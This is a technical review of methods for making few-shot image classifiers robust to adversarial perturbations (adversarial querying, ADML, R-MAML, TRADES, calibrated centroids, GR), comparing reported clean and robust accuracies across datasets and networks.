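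The trucks and launchers from the two-feature example can also serve as base classes in a training episode. The unaltered launcher query has features (4.5, 3), and the head gives "launcher" a probability of 98%. The loss is about 0.02, so in an ordinary episode this image would barely change the extractor. The attack moves the features to (3.5, 3), which lowers the probability of "launcher" to 2% and raises the loss to 4.0. The loss is now about 55 times as sensitive to the gap between the two class scores, so the image strongly influences the update.

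The update can reduce that loss by making the features change less when the pixels change. It can also push the two class centres further apart, because the centres are averages of the extractor's outputs and the gradient runs through the support images too.

After training, the user adapts the model to five clean images of a new class without generating any attacks, so adding a class takes no more computation than with a normally trained learner.

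### Training time

Goldblum and colleagues estimate that meta-learning with an $n$-step attack requires $n+1$ times as many gradient steps as normal meta-learning, or eight times as many for a seven-step attack. The running times they measured on four consumer graphics cards increased by a smaller factor.

| Learner | Hours per epoch, normal | Hours per epoch, AQ | Ratio | Hours for 60 epochs of AQ |
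|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 0.047 | 0.065 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| R2-D2 | 0.067 | 0.182 | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| MetaOptNet | 0.326 | 1.543 | 4.7 | 92.6 |

Even the slowest learner trains in about four days on modest hardware. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples*, leave attacks out of training. They report that their method takes 1.69 times as long as standard training and is about five times faster than adversarial meta-learning.

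### Five-shot results at 8/255

Goldblum and colleagues compared AQ with a robust transfer baseline. For the baseline, they adversarially trained the same extractor on all base classes without episodes, using seven-step PGD. They then fitted the same kind of head to the support images of each new task. The attack at test time was 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Five-way, five-shot | Mini-ImageNet, clean | Mini-ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, robust |
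|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, normal training | 73.02% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| R2-D2, AQ | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
| R2-D2, robust transfer | 39.13% | 25.33% | 53.26% | 33.33% |
| MetaOptNet, AQ | 60.71% | 28.08% | 71.07% | 43.79% |
| MetaOptNet, robust transfer | 50.23% | 22.45% | 60.72% | 35.11% |
| ProtoNet, AQ | 52.04% | 27.99% | 63.53% | 40.11% |
| ProtoNet, robust transfer | 31.14% | 22.31% | 45.98% | 35.63% |
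| MAML, AQ | 33.45% | 23.07% | – | – |
| MAML, robust transfer | 32.79% | 18.03% | – | – |
| ADML | 47.75% | 18.49% | – | – |

AQ beats the transfer baseline on both measures for every learner, but robustness is still low. On Mini-ImageNet, R2-D2's accuracy under attack is 31.52%, about one seventh of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, and the attack makes the model misclassify nearly half of the images it gets right when they are clean. On CIFAR-FS, accuracy under attack is 44.80%, a little under a third of the way.

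A more thorough search for perturbations might find more errors. With 20 random starting points per image, R2-D2's robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell slightly, to 30.31%. On CIFAR-FS it was 46.57%, higher than the 44.80% from a single start. Extra restarts cannot raise robust accuracy if the model and the images stay the same. Something else must have differed between the two tests, so differences of a point or two between these figures mean little.

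The transfer baseline's poor clean accuracy is odd, because transfer learning does well in ordinary few-shot tests. A reviewer of the paper raised this in 2020, and later work supports the reviewer's point. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) and *Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations* (2022) both report good robustness without episodic training.

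### ADML and the trouble with one-step tests

The last row of the table is an earlier method, ADML (adversarial meta-learner), from Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*. ADML extends MAML by adapting two copies of the model in each episode, one to attacked support images and one to clean support images:

$$\theta_{\text{adv}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(F_\theta, S_{\text{adv}}), \qquad \theta_{\text{c}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(F_\theta, S_{\text{c}})$$

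The outer loop then crosses them over. It scores the copy that adapted to attacked images on clean queries, and the copy that adapted to clean images on attacked queries:

$$\min_\theta \; L(F_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}, Q_{\text{c}}) \quad \text{and} \quad \min_\theta \; L(F_{\theta_{\text{c}}}, Q_{\text{adv}})$$

The second of these objectives is AQ applied to MAML. Yin and colleagues argue that the crossing is essential. When they mixed clean and attacked images in both loops, accuracy under attack on five-shot Mini-ImageNet was 41.65%, compared with 57.03% for ADML. ADML's clean accuracy was 59.38%, so the attack appeared to lower its accuracy by only about two points.

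Yin and colleagues trained and tested with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), using a perturbation size of 2 (apparently in brightness levels). Undefended MAML kept 36.65% accuracy under this attack, while Goldblum and colleagues measured 0.03% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

Yin and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on their single-step attack. On five-shot CIFAR100 tasks, ADML scored 65.68% against perturbations of size 2 but only 59.15% against perturbations of size 0.2. An attacker allowed the larger size can also use the smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the allowed size increases. The single-step attack at size 2 must therefore have missed more damaging perturbations.

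Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented ADML and measured 18.49% under PGD, slightly below random guessing. The drop from 57.03% came with a stronger attack, a larger budget and a new implementation whose clean accuracy was almost 12 points lower, so it can't all be attributed to the number of attack steps.

They also conclude that AQ is more accurate and more robust than ADML, which is true when AQ uses R2-D2. But ADML is a form of MAML, and when AQ also uses MAML, its robust accuracy is 4.6 points higher than ADML's and its clean accuracy is 14.3 points lower. The rest of AQ's advantage comes from being able to use a better learner.

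### Attacking the support images as well

Goldblum and colleagues found that attacking the support images as well as the queries lowered both clean and robust accuracy for MAML on five-shot Mini-ImageNet. Attacking only the queries gave 33.45% clean and 23.07% robust accuracy, while attacking both sets gave 29.98% and 22.55%. Attacking both sets also doubles the number of attacks computed during training.

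The gap was much larger on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. Robust accuracy was 95.85% for the model trained with attacks on only the query images and 77.73% for the model trained with attacks on both the query and support images. The second model's accuracy rose to 95.65% when the researchers also attacked the support images at test time. This suggests that it had learned to adapt to attacked support images and did poorly when it received clean ones.

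Query images represent the images the classifier will face in use, so the loss on attacked queries directly estimates how well it will perform under attack. Attacking support images during training is useful only if the real support images will be attacked too. Without attacked queries, the training objective doesn't penalize mistakes under attack. In the earlier test, MAML trained with attacks only during adaptation reached just 1.55% robust accuracy.

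Two reviewers wanted a better explanation of why perturbing the queries is enough. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) partly explain this in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. In one-shot tests on Mini-ImageNet, training with attacks in both loops gave nearly the same robust accuracy as training with attacks in the outer loop only, at every budget up to 10/255. They then searched for input changes that most strongly activate individual features. For both robust models, the resulting pictures followed the outlines of objects, while those for normally trained MAML did not. The pictures also changed little when the robust model adapted to a new task. So the robustness seems to lie in features shaped by the outer loop, and a few gradient steps on clean images leave those features mostly intact.

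### Adapting the whole network or only its last layer

Goldblum and colleagues had MAML adapt only its last layer, rather than the whole network, during both training and testing. On five-shot Mini-ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy from 33.45% to 40.06% and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%. They link this result to earlier work on transfer learning, which found that retraining early layers destroys robustness. Adapting to five clean images does not train the network to resist attacks, so it is safer to keep the feature extractor fixed during adaptation.

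Wang and colleagues tried the same restriction in one-shot tests at 2/255 and got a different result. Clean accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.46%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 22.9% to 22.7%. Their training gave most of the weight to clean images, and with one support image and small perturbations, full adaptation may have had less robustness to destroy. In both experiments, freezing the extractor did not reduce robustness much. It also cut training time by a third in Wang and colleagues' tests.

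### The choice of head

R2-D2 has the best robust accuracy of the AQ models, although MetaOptNet is more accurate on clean images and has a larger extractor. Goldblum and colleagues put all three heads on R2-D2's extractor to separate the effect of the head from that of the extractor.

| Head on the R2-D2 extractor, trained with AQ | Mini-ImageNet, five-shot, robust | CIFAR-FS, five-shot, robust |
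|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (R2-D2) | 31.52% | 44.80% |
| Support vector machine (MetaOptNet) | 24.68% | 41.90% |
| Class averages (ProtoNet) | 28.39% | 40.59% |

After normal training with this extractor, the first two heads are almost equally accurate on clean Mini-ImageNet images, at 73.02% and 73.15%, so the difference of almost seven points appears only with AQ.

An unusual image may harm ridge regression less than a support vector machine, because ridge regression uses all 25 support images while a support vector machine depends on those nearest to the boundary. The experiments don't test that explanation. They also used one common set of untuned training settings, and the error estimate of 0.13 points covers only the sampling of test images, not the variation between training runs. The seven-point gap on Mini-ImageNet is probably too large to be noise, but the order of the support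 vector machine and class averages reverses between the two data sets.

### TRADES and defences that change the image

AQ's loss uses only attacked images. TRADES, an alternative loss from the literature on ordinary adversarial training, combines a clean loss with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

$$L(F, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(F(x),\, F(x+\delta)\big)$$

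Here $D$ measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and a larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on stability. Goldblum and colleagues used this loss on the query images, with R2-D2 as the learner.

| Loss on the queries, five-shot | Mini-ImageNet, clean | Mini-ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
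| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 1$ | 56.02% | 30.96% | 66.29% | 45.59% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 3$ | 51.51% | 32.30% | 61.41% | 46.54% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda = 6$ | 34.29% | 22.04% | 58.32% | 45.89% |

The best TRADES setting gains 0.8 points of robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet but loses 6.4 points of clean accuracy. At the highest weight on the stability penalty, both measures collapse. A network that gives every image the same answer has a stability penalty of zero, so too much weight on the penalty can pull training towards this useless solution. A reviewer pointed out that robust accuracy kept rising with the weight in the original TRADES experiments, and asked the researchers to investigate the discrepancy.

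The remaining alternatives avoid adversarial training by cleaning each image before classification. DefenseGAN replaces the image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. The super-resolution defence removes noise and then sharpens the result. When applied before a normally trained R2-D2 on five-shot CIFAR-FS, DefenseGAN reached 28.05% robust accuracy and super-resolution reached 23.00%, compared with 44.80% for AQ. Both defences had 35.15% clean accuracy according to the paper (the identical figures may be a copying error), compared with 69.25% for AQ.

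These defences did badly despite an unfair advantage. Their generator and sharpening network trained on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, including those meant to be new to the few-shot learner. For a rare vehicle, there would be no images of the new class to train on, and a generator not trained on launchers could well replace a launcher with a truck.

Goldblum and colleagues also added a denoising block inside the network, a design that had worked in very large ImageNet models. Robust accuracy with AQ was 31.14% with the block and 31.52% without it.

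### The loss of clean accuracy

The five NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Goldblum and colleagues had two main complaints. Several found the method too obvious, and one called it an "almost out-of-the-box" use of adversarial training. This criticism of its novelty has no bearing on whether AQ works. The second complaint, that AQ lowers clean accuracy, matters more to a user. The drop is 13 to 18 points in the five-shot tests with ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet. In their response to the reviews, the researchers said the drop was smaller with a newer learner, MCT.

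One reviewer suggested averaging clean and robust accuracy, since an attacker may choose to do nothing. On five-shot Mini-ImageNet, this gives 44.7% for R2-D2 with AQ and 36.5% without. The average assumes that half of the images are under attack. More generally, if an opponent attacks a share $p$ of the images, AQ gives more correct answers when

$$57.87(1-p) + 31.52\,p > 73.02(1-p)$$

which means $p$ above about 32%. On CIFAR-FS, the threshold is 23%. If attacks are rarer than that, AQ produces more errors in total. It could still be the right choice where the attacked images are the ones that matter, such as the few that show a missile launcher.

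The same reviewer noted that the data sets are small and do not test how well a model performs when the new images come from a different source than the base classes. In Mini-ImageNet, the novel and base classes come from the same collection of photographs. A vehicle recognition system may have to learn a new vehicle from images taken by another sensor or at another angle, and AQ's results do not cover that case.

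### R-MAML: weighting clean and attacked queries

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) responded to AQ's computing cost and loss of clean accuracy with a method that switches between clean and adversarial updates during training. Wang and colleagues kept both kinds of query image in every update and gave each a weight. Their framework, R-MAML, adds a robustness penalty $R$, the loss under attack, to both loops of MAML:

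$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta_i', Q_i) + \gamma_{\text{out}} R(\theta_i', Q_i)\Big]$$

$$\theta_i' = \arg\min_{\theta_i}\Big[L(\theta_i, S_i) + \gamma_{\text{in}} R(\theta_i, S_i)\Big]$$

In practice, a few gradient steps from $\theta$ approximate the inner minimum. When both weights are above zero, both the support and query images are attacked. AQ is the special case with $\gamma_{\text{in}} = 0$ and an infinite $\gamma_{\text{out}}$, so only the attacked queries count in the outer loss. Wang and colleagues also set $\gamma_{\text{in}} = 0$ but chose $\gamma_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, so the clean loss counts five times as much as the loss under attack.

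They then replaced the ten-step PGD used in training with a single gradient step from a random starting point. Training time per epoch fell from 54 to 44 minutes, with almost no change in accuracy. They still tested the models with ten-step PGD. ADML's results were unreliable because it used a one-step attack for both training and testing.

Their last addition is a contrastive term, which teaches the extractor to recognise different versions of the same image. For an image $x$ with feature vector $r(x)$, let $x^+$ be a cropped, rotated or adversarially perturbed version of it, and let the $x^-$ be other images. The term is

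$$-\log \frac{e^{\,r(x)\cdot r(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,r(x)\cdot r(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^-} e^{\,r(x)\cdot r(x^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the comparison separates similar from dissimilar vectors. Minimising the term draws the features of an image and its attacked version together and pushes the features of different images apart. No labels appear in the formula, so unlabelled images can be used. On Mini-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues took as many extra unlabelled images from ImageNet as Mini-ImageNet itself contains.

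The following results are for one-shot Mini-ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget in the AQ experiments.

| Method, one-shot, 2/255 | Extra unlabelled images | Clean | Robust | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, normal training | no | 43.6% | 3.17% | 42 |
| AQ | no | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| R-MAML, ten-step attack | no | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| R-MAML, ten-step attack, last layer only | no | 37.46% | 22.7% | 36 |
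| R-MAML, one-step attack | no | 40.82% | 23.04% | 44 |
| R-MAML with TRADES | no | 39.06% | 23.56% | – |
| R-MAML with TRADES | yes | 37.1% | 25.51% | – |
| R-MAML with contrastive learning | yes | 38.60% | 26.81% | – |

AQ has the highest robust accuracy among the methods that use no extra images, but its clean accuracy is poor. Compared with one-step R-MAML, it is 1.9 points more accurate under attack and 11.2 points less accurate on clean images. By the same calculation as before, AQ gives more correct answers than R-MAML only if the opponent attacks more than 86% of the images. R-MAML with contrastive learning beats AQ on both measures, but it uses twice as many images. This is a realistic option for someone who has plenty of unlabelled vehicle images, though the rare vehicle will seldom appear in them.

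The adversarially trained models in the table score between 22.7% and 26.8% under attack, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, even though the attacker can change each pixel value by only two brightness levels. Using the larger ResNet18 as the extractor didn't improve accuracy under attack. AQ scored 20.05% and R-MAML with contrastive learning scored 21.47%, although the latter's clean accuracy rose to 43.98%.

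### Comparing results across budgets

R-MAML's results at 2/255 cannot be compared with AQ's at 8/255. On one-shot Mini-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured 24.9% robust accuracy for AQ with MAML at 2/255, while Goldblum and colleagues measured 17.9% at 8/255. The method is the same, so the seven-point difference must come from the attack budget and the details of training and testing. Only the comparison within Wang and colleagues' table supports the claim that R-MAML, with 26.81% at 2/255, improves on AQ.

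Wang and colleagues also tested at a budget of 8 on CIFAR-FS. In the five-shot setting, AQ with MAML scored 52.32% clean and 33.96% robust accuracy. R-MAML scored 57.46% and 34.72% with TRADES and no extra images, and 57.95% and 35.30% with contrastive learning. Here the weighted objective beat AQ on both measures even without additional images.

In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, AQ with R2-D2 reached 69.25% and 44.80% on the same data set and at the same budget, under an attack with twice as many steps. The comparison is rough because the two teams' training set-ups differ, but the gap is at least nine points on both measures. Switching from MAML to R2-D2 probably matters more than all of R-MAML's refinements together. The weighted objective and the contrastive term don't depend on MAML, so they could be added to R2-D2, but Wang and colleagues tested them only with MAML.

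### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added new ways to represent and adapt to a class, but it gives little reason to revise the estimate of five-shot robustness at 8/255. ANROT-HELANet, from Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, replaces ProtoNet's class centres with probability distributions, so that each class has a spread as well as a position. It compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ by their Hellinger distance,

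$$D_H^2(p,q) = 1 - \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;dz$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Because the distance cannot exceed 1, a single outlying image has a limited effect on training. The training data combine clean images, images with random noise, and examples made by applying a one-step FGSM attack to the network's internal feature maps instead of the pixels.

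The reported accuracy under FGSM is 88.1% at $\epsilon = 0.05$, 78.0% at 0.10 and 68.6% at 0.25. If $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the brightness range, 0.05 is about 13/255, a larger budget than AQ's. Yet 88.1% is higher than the clean accuracy of any undefended learner that Goldblum and colleagues tested on the two photograph sets. These results come from a one-step attack, so, like ADML's 57.03%, they are not comparable with AQ's 31.52%. Accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.30 was 84.0%, higher than under FGSM at 0.10, which again shows that tolerance of noise is a poor predictor of tolerance of attacks.

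Other recent papers use "few-shot" to mean that attack examples are scarce. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses MAML to train a classifier of radio signal types, with each attack as a separate task, so that it can adapt quickly to an unfamiliar attack from a few adversarial samples. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues study training in stages, each with only a few adversarial examples. Such methods might help a classifier that already recognizes a vehicle to withstand a new kind of attack, but they do not address learning to recognize a vehicle from five images.

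Kumano's 2026 transformers are closer to AQ because they are also adversarially trained on many small classification tasks and then learn new classes from labelled examples. For the photograph tests, Kumano started adversarial training from a normally trained model and used ten-step PGD. The final tests used two stronger attacks with 100 iterations each: APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. This evaluation is more demanding than the 20-step PGD used for AQ's main results, although Kumano's tasks had two classes instead of five.

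## Comparisons with ordinary adversarial training and a simple classifier

Goldblum and colleagues found that adversarial training on the base classes without practice episodes gave clearly worse results than AQ. Subramanya and Pirsiavash reported in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer* (2022) that this training matches or beats AQ with the right head. The disagreement matters to anyone building a vehicle classifier because ordinary adversarial training is simpler and can use any robust training method developed for large data sets.

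### Training once on all base classes

Subramanya and Pirsiavash use the same two steps as Goldblum and colleagues' transfer baseline. They adversarially train a network on all the base classes at once, then fit a new head to the clean support images of each task. The adversarial training runs for 250 epochs with seven-step PGD at 8/255, and the extractor stays frozen afterwards.

They object to episodes because the labels keep changing. Trucks might be class 3 in one episode and class 1 in the next, so the network learns to adapt quickly without learning what a truck is. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly, and an episode still rewards features that keep images of the same class together.

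They also average the extractor's weights over time. After each training step, the program updates a second copy of the weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

This copy mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, which is less than two passes through Mini-ImageNet's base images. It smooths out fluctuations in training, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash use it for all new tasks.

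### The calibrated centroid

The simplest head is a linear classifier fitted to the support features. Subramanya and Pirsiavash get better robustness from a *calibrated nearest centroid*, which works like ProtoNet's class averages but borrows from the base classes. For each support image with feature vector $z$, it finds the $m$ nearest base-class centres $\mu_i^b$ and averages them with $z$:

$$\mu(z) = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z + \sum_{i \in N(z)} \mu_i^b\Big)$$

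Here $N(z)$ is the set of those $m$ base classes. The best value they found was $m = 2$. In a five-shot task, the centre of the new class is the average of its five calibrated vectors. They take the square root of every feature beforehand to bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian. At the end, they scale the centres and the query to length one, so a query goes to the centre closest in direction.

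The five truck images from the two-feature example were at (1, 4), (2, 5), (1, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2). Leaving out the square roots and the scaling, suppose that the two nearest base classes are vans, centred at (1, 4), and buses, centred at (2, 6). The atypical truck at (4, 2) then becomes

$$\frac{(4,2) + (1,4) + (2,6)}{3} = (2.33,\ 4)$$

and the average of all five calibrated vectors is (1.67, 4.67). Without the atypical truck it would be (1.5, 4.83). The odd image therefore moves the centre by 0.17 along each axis, compared with 0.5 for a plain average.

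The gain from calibration depends on choosing suitable neighbours. If the base classes also included cranes, centred at (7, 1), the atypical truck would be closest to cranes and vans. The centre would then move by 0.5 along each axis, as much as without calibration.

With $m = 2$, only a third of each centre comes from the new images. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, errors in the estimated centre help the attacker. Calibration reduces the error caused by having few images, but it also pulls the centre away from its true position. It does little to separate two new classes with the same neighbours, since both receive the same base centres. New classes could often share neighbours when there are only ten vehicle classes, as in MSTAR.

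### Five-shot results on four photograph sets

Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained AQ themselves for comparison. The longer account of their work, *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, adds CUB (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species) and TieredImageNet (351 base classes and 160 novel ones) to Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS. All the results below use an 18-layer network, ResNet18, and 20-step PGD at 8/255.

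| Five-way, five-shot | AQ, clean | AQ, robust | Linear head, clean | Linear head, robust | Calibrated centroid, clean | Calibrated centroid, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 59.32% | 32.18% | 61.35% | 30.63% | 61.30% | 33.41% |
| CIFAR-FS | 64.98% | 34.24% | 62.23% | 31.60% | 64.36% | 39.13% |
| CUB | 68.42% | 37.10% | 69.83% | 37.06% | 71.51% | 44.33% |
| TieredImageNet | 66.72% | 43.73% | 68.48% | 40.30% | 68.50% | 44.64% |

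The calibrated centroid is the most robust on all four datasets, but its lead over AQ is only 1.2 points on Mini-ImageNet and 0.9 on TieredImageNet. Each figure has a 95% error margin of 0.5 to 0.7 points, which covers only variation from the choice of test tasks. A second training run could plausibly reverse the order on those two datasets.

With a plain linear head, ordinary adversarial training is less robust than AQ on three datasets and matches it on the bird dataset. Its lead over AQ therefore comes from the calibrated head, which was not tested with AQ. AQ's extractor could also use this head, because computing the base-class centres takes only one pass through the base images.

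Another reason to doubt the five-point lead on CIFAR-FS is that the 34.24% robust accuracy Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured for AQ looks like the result of an unusually weak run. Goldblum and colleagues reported 44.80% for AQ with R2-D2, nearly six points more than Subramanya and Pirsiavash's calibrated centroid. A third team, discussed below, measured 44.01% for AQ with a 12-layer network.

Every class in CUB is a bird, so the nearest base classes are probably good substitutes for a new one. The calibrated centroid outperforms the linear head by 7.3 points on this dataset. This is encouraging for vehicle recognition, where all the classes are vehicles, but similarity can't be the whole explanation because the gain is 7.5 points on CIFAR-FS, which has mixed classes.

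TieredImageNet has more than five times as many base classes as Mini-ImageNet, and robust accuracy on it is about 11 points higher with either method. The test classes also differ, so the extra base classes may not explain the whole gain. Still, the gain is much larger than the gap between the methods, and it is consistent with the theory that robustness on a new class depends heavily on what the model learns from the base classes.

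### Other networks and training time

The choice of network changes the comparison a great deal.

| Five-shot Mini-ImageNet | AQ, clean | AQ, robust | Linear head, robust | Calibrated centroid, clean | Calibrated centroid, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet12 | 69.69% | 35.55% | 35.29% | 66.48% | 38.83% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% | 33.62% | 32.29% | 70.13% | 35.40% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11% | 33.62% | 30.52% | 63.60% | 36.06% |
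| DenseNet121 | 56.65% | 17.77% | 27.89% | 58.59% | 32.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.97% | 16.69% | 27.11% | 60.92% | 33.87% |

On the two DenseNets, AQ does worse than guessing under attack, although its clean accuracy is above 55%. Ordinary adversarial training with a linear head reaches 27% to 28% under attack on the same networks, so the networks themselves can be robust. Subramanya and Pirsiavash conclude that adversarial meta-learning is hard to scale to larger networks. Alternatively, AQ's settings may have suited the smaller networks and needed changing for DenseNet.

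Ordinary adversarial training took slightly less time than AQ. With WideResNet-28-10 on four graphics cards, AQ took 1.7 hours per epoch for 60 epochs, or about 100 hours. Ordinary adversarial training took 0.36 hours per epoch for 250 epochs, or about 90 hours.

### What the head and weight averaging contribute

Subramanya and Pirsiavash varied the head and the weight averaging separately, using ResNet18 on five-shot Mini-ImageNet. They also tested *distribution calibration*, an earlier method for improving clean accuracy. It uses the mean and spread of similar base classes to draw many artificial feature vectors for each new class from a Gaussian distribution, then fits a logistic regression classifier to them.

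| Head | Clean, no weight averaging | Robust, no weight averaging | Clean, with weight averaging | Robust, with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 59.30% | 27.96% | 61.35% | 30.63% |
| Calibrated centroid | 58.22% | 30.42% | 61.30% | 33.41% |
| Distribution calibration | 58.04% | 13.97% | 59.78% | 19.49% |

Replacing the linear head with the calibrated centroid adds about three points of robust accuracy, and weight averaging adds about three more. Without either one, the method would fall short of AQ's 32.18%. Weight averaging can be used with episodic training, so AQ could use it too. A fair test of episodic training would give both methods the same averaging and head, but Subramanya and Pirsiavash don't report one.

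The last row shows that the choice of classifier head can greatly reduce robustness. With the same extractor and almost the same clean accuracy, distribution calibration scores 19.49% under attack, compared with 33.41% for the calibrated centroid. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suggest that the classifier becomes biased towards the artificial clean features. These features have no corresponding images, so adversarial training can't use pixel attacks on them.

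A made-up case shows how this could happen. Suppose two classes differ by 4 on one feature, which has a standard deviation of 2, and by 1 on another, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker can shift each feature by 0.6. A centroid head weights the features by the differences, 4 and 1, and classifies about 86% of clean inputs and 75% of attacked inputs correctly. A classifier fitted to plenty of clean samples divides each difference by the feature's variance, so its weights are 1 and 100. It is almost perfect on clean inputs but classifies only 20% of attacked inputs correctly, because it relies mostly on the second feature, which the attacker can push past the midpoint between the classes.

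### Attacking the support images when fitting the head

Attacking the support images while fitting the new head might improve robustness, since the head otherwise learns only from clean images. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried this with the linear head in one-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks. Robust accuracy was 19.56% with clean support images, 18.83% with seven-step attacks on them and 19.01% with 20-step attacks. All three are slightly below the accuracy of random guessing, so the test shows little about whether attacking the support images helps.

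Goldblum and colleagues' five-shot results support the same conclusion. When they attacked the support images during test-time adaptation, the robust accuracy of MAML trained with AQ rose by only 0.2 points, too little to justify the extra computation, whether the model adapted all its layers or just the last one.

### Why the two transfer results clash

The two teams' best robust results for AQ on five-shot Mini-ImageNet with R2-D2 and ResNet18 are within two points of each other on both clean and attacked images. Their results for ordinary adversarial training differ more. Goldblum and colleagues' R2-D2 transfer model is 22 points less accurate than the other team's linear head on clean images and 5 points less accurate under attack.

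Such a large difference in clean accuracy suggests that the earlier transfer model was poorly trained. It was also less robust than its headline figure implies. When Goldblum and colleagues attacked it from 20 random starting points per image, its robust accuracy dropped from 25.33% to 19.75%, while AQ's dropped by only about one percentage point.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a 60-epoch training schedule with untuned settings, whereas Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained for 250 epochs and used a fiftieth of the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the extractor. They also averaged the weights, but this explains little of the gap, since their linear head still reached 59.30% clean accuracy without averaging.

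When both teams used 12-layer networks, Goldblum and colleagues' transfer model with MetaOptNet's head was still about 16 points behind Subramanya and Pirsiavash's linear head on clean images and 13 points behind under attack, so network size doesn't explain the gap either.

The remaining possible causes are the head and the other training settings. A result from *Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations*, by Junhao Dong and three co-authors, makes the head a less likely cause. Their baseline, ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs followed by ProtoNet's class averages, reached 60.65% clean accuracy, while Goldblum and colleagues got only 31.14% from class averages on a transferred extractor. The baseline's robust accuracy of 47.41% is surprisingly high.

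| Head on the 12-layer transfer model, five-shot Mini-ImageNet | Transfer, clean | Transfer, robust | The same team's AQ, clean | The same team's AQ, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 50.23% | 22.45% | 60.71% | 28.08% |
| Linear | 65.83% | 35.29% | 69.69% | 35.55% |
| Class averages | 60.65% | 47.41% | 64.47% | 30.80% |

Each row comes from a different team, in the order just described. All three used 20-step PGD at 8/255. AQ is 5.6 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training in one team's results, level with it in another's, and 16.6 points less robust in the third's. The transfer model's robust accuracy varies by 25 points between teams, far more than most improvements claimed in this field. None of the teams reran another's recipe with only one setting changed, so it is unknown how much the number of epochs, the weight decay and the details of the network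 each contribute to these differences.

### Generalisable representations and the feature purifier

Dong and his co-authors built their 2022 method, which later comparisons abbreviate to GR, by adding three components to ordinary adversarial training.

A small auxiliary classifier predicts from each feature vector whether the image was clean or attacked. The extractor learns to make this prediction easy, so its features retain information about the attack. R-MAML's contrastive term does nearly the opposite, pulling the features of a clean image and its attacked version together.

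The second component gives more weight to images that are easy to attack. If the seven-step attack first changes the prediction at step $t$ and raises the loss by $v$, the weight is

$$w = \frac12 \cdot \frac{1 + \tanh(4 - 10t/7)}{2} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest rise in the batch. An image that fails after one step and has the largest rise gets a weight of almost 1. An image that fails only at the seventh step, with a quarter of the largest rise, gets about 0.13.

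The third component, the *feature purifier*, is a small network placed after the extractor. It learns to turn the features of an attacked image into those of the clean original and to leave clean features unchanged. At test time, the attacker knows about the purifier and computes the attack through it as well.

With a 12-layer network on five-shot Mini-ImageNet, GR scored 64.60% on clean images and 50.71% under PGD, compared with 64.47% and 30.80% for AQ. On CIFAR-FS, GR scored 66.99% on clean images and 52.66% under PGD, compared with 65.78% and 44.01% for AQ. On Mini-ImageNet, the baseline without GR's three components already had a robust accuracy 16.6 points higher than AQ's. Adding any one component raised the baseline's robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points, and adding all three raised it by 3.3 points.

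Two results give reason to doubt the size of that lead. In these tests, R-MAML with the same network scored 44.75% under a one-step attack and 45.78% under 20-step PGD. A proper 20-step attack should lower accuracy more than a one-step attack, so PGD probably missed some perturbations that would have fooled R-MAML. GR's own robust accuracy fell only from 50.71% to 42.43% when the budget doubled to 16/255, while AQ's fell from 30.80% to 8.13%. GR may be that robust, but PGD may also have missed effective perturbations against it. Dong later tested GR with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and measured 47.59%. This supports the original figure, although an independent test would be more convincing.

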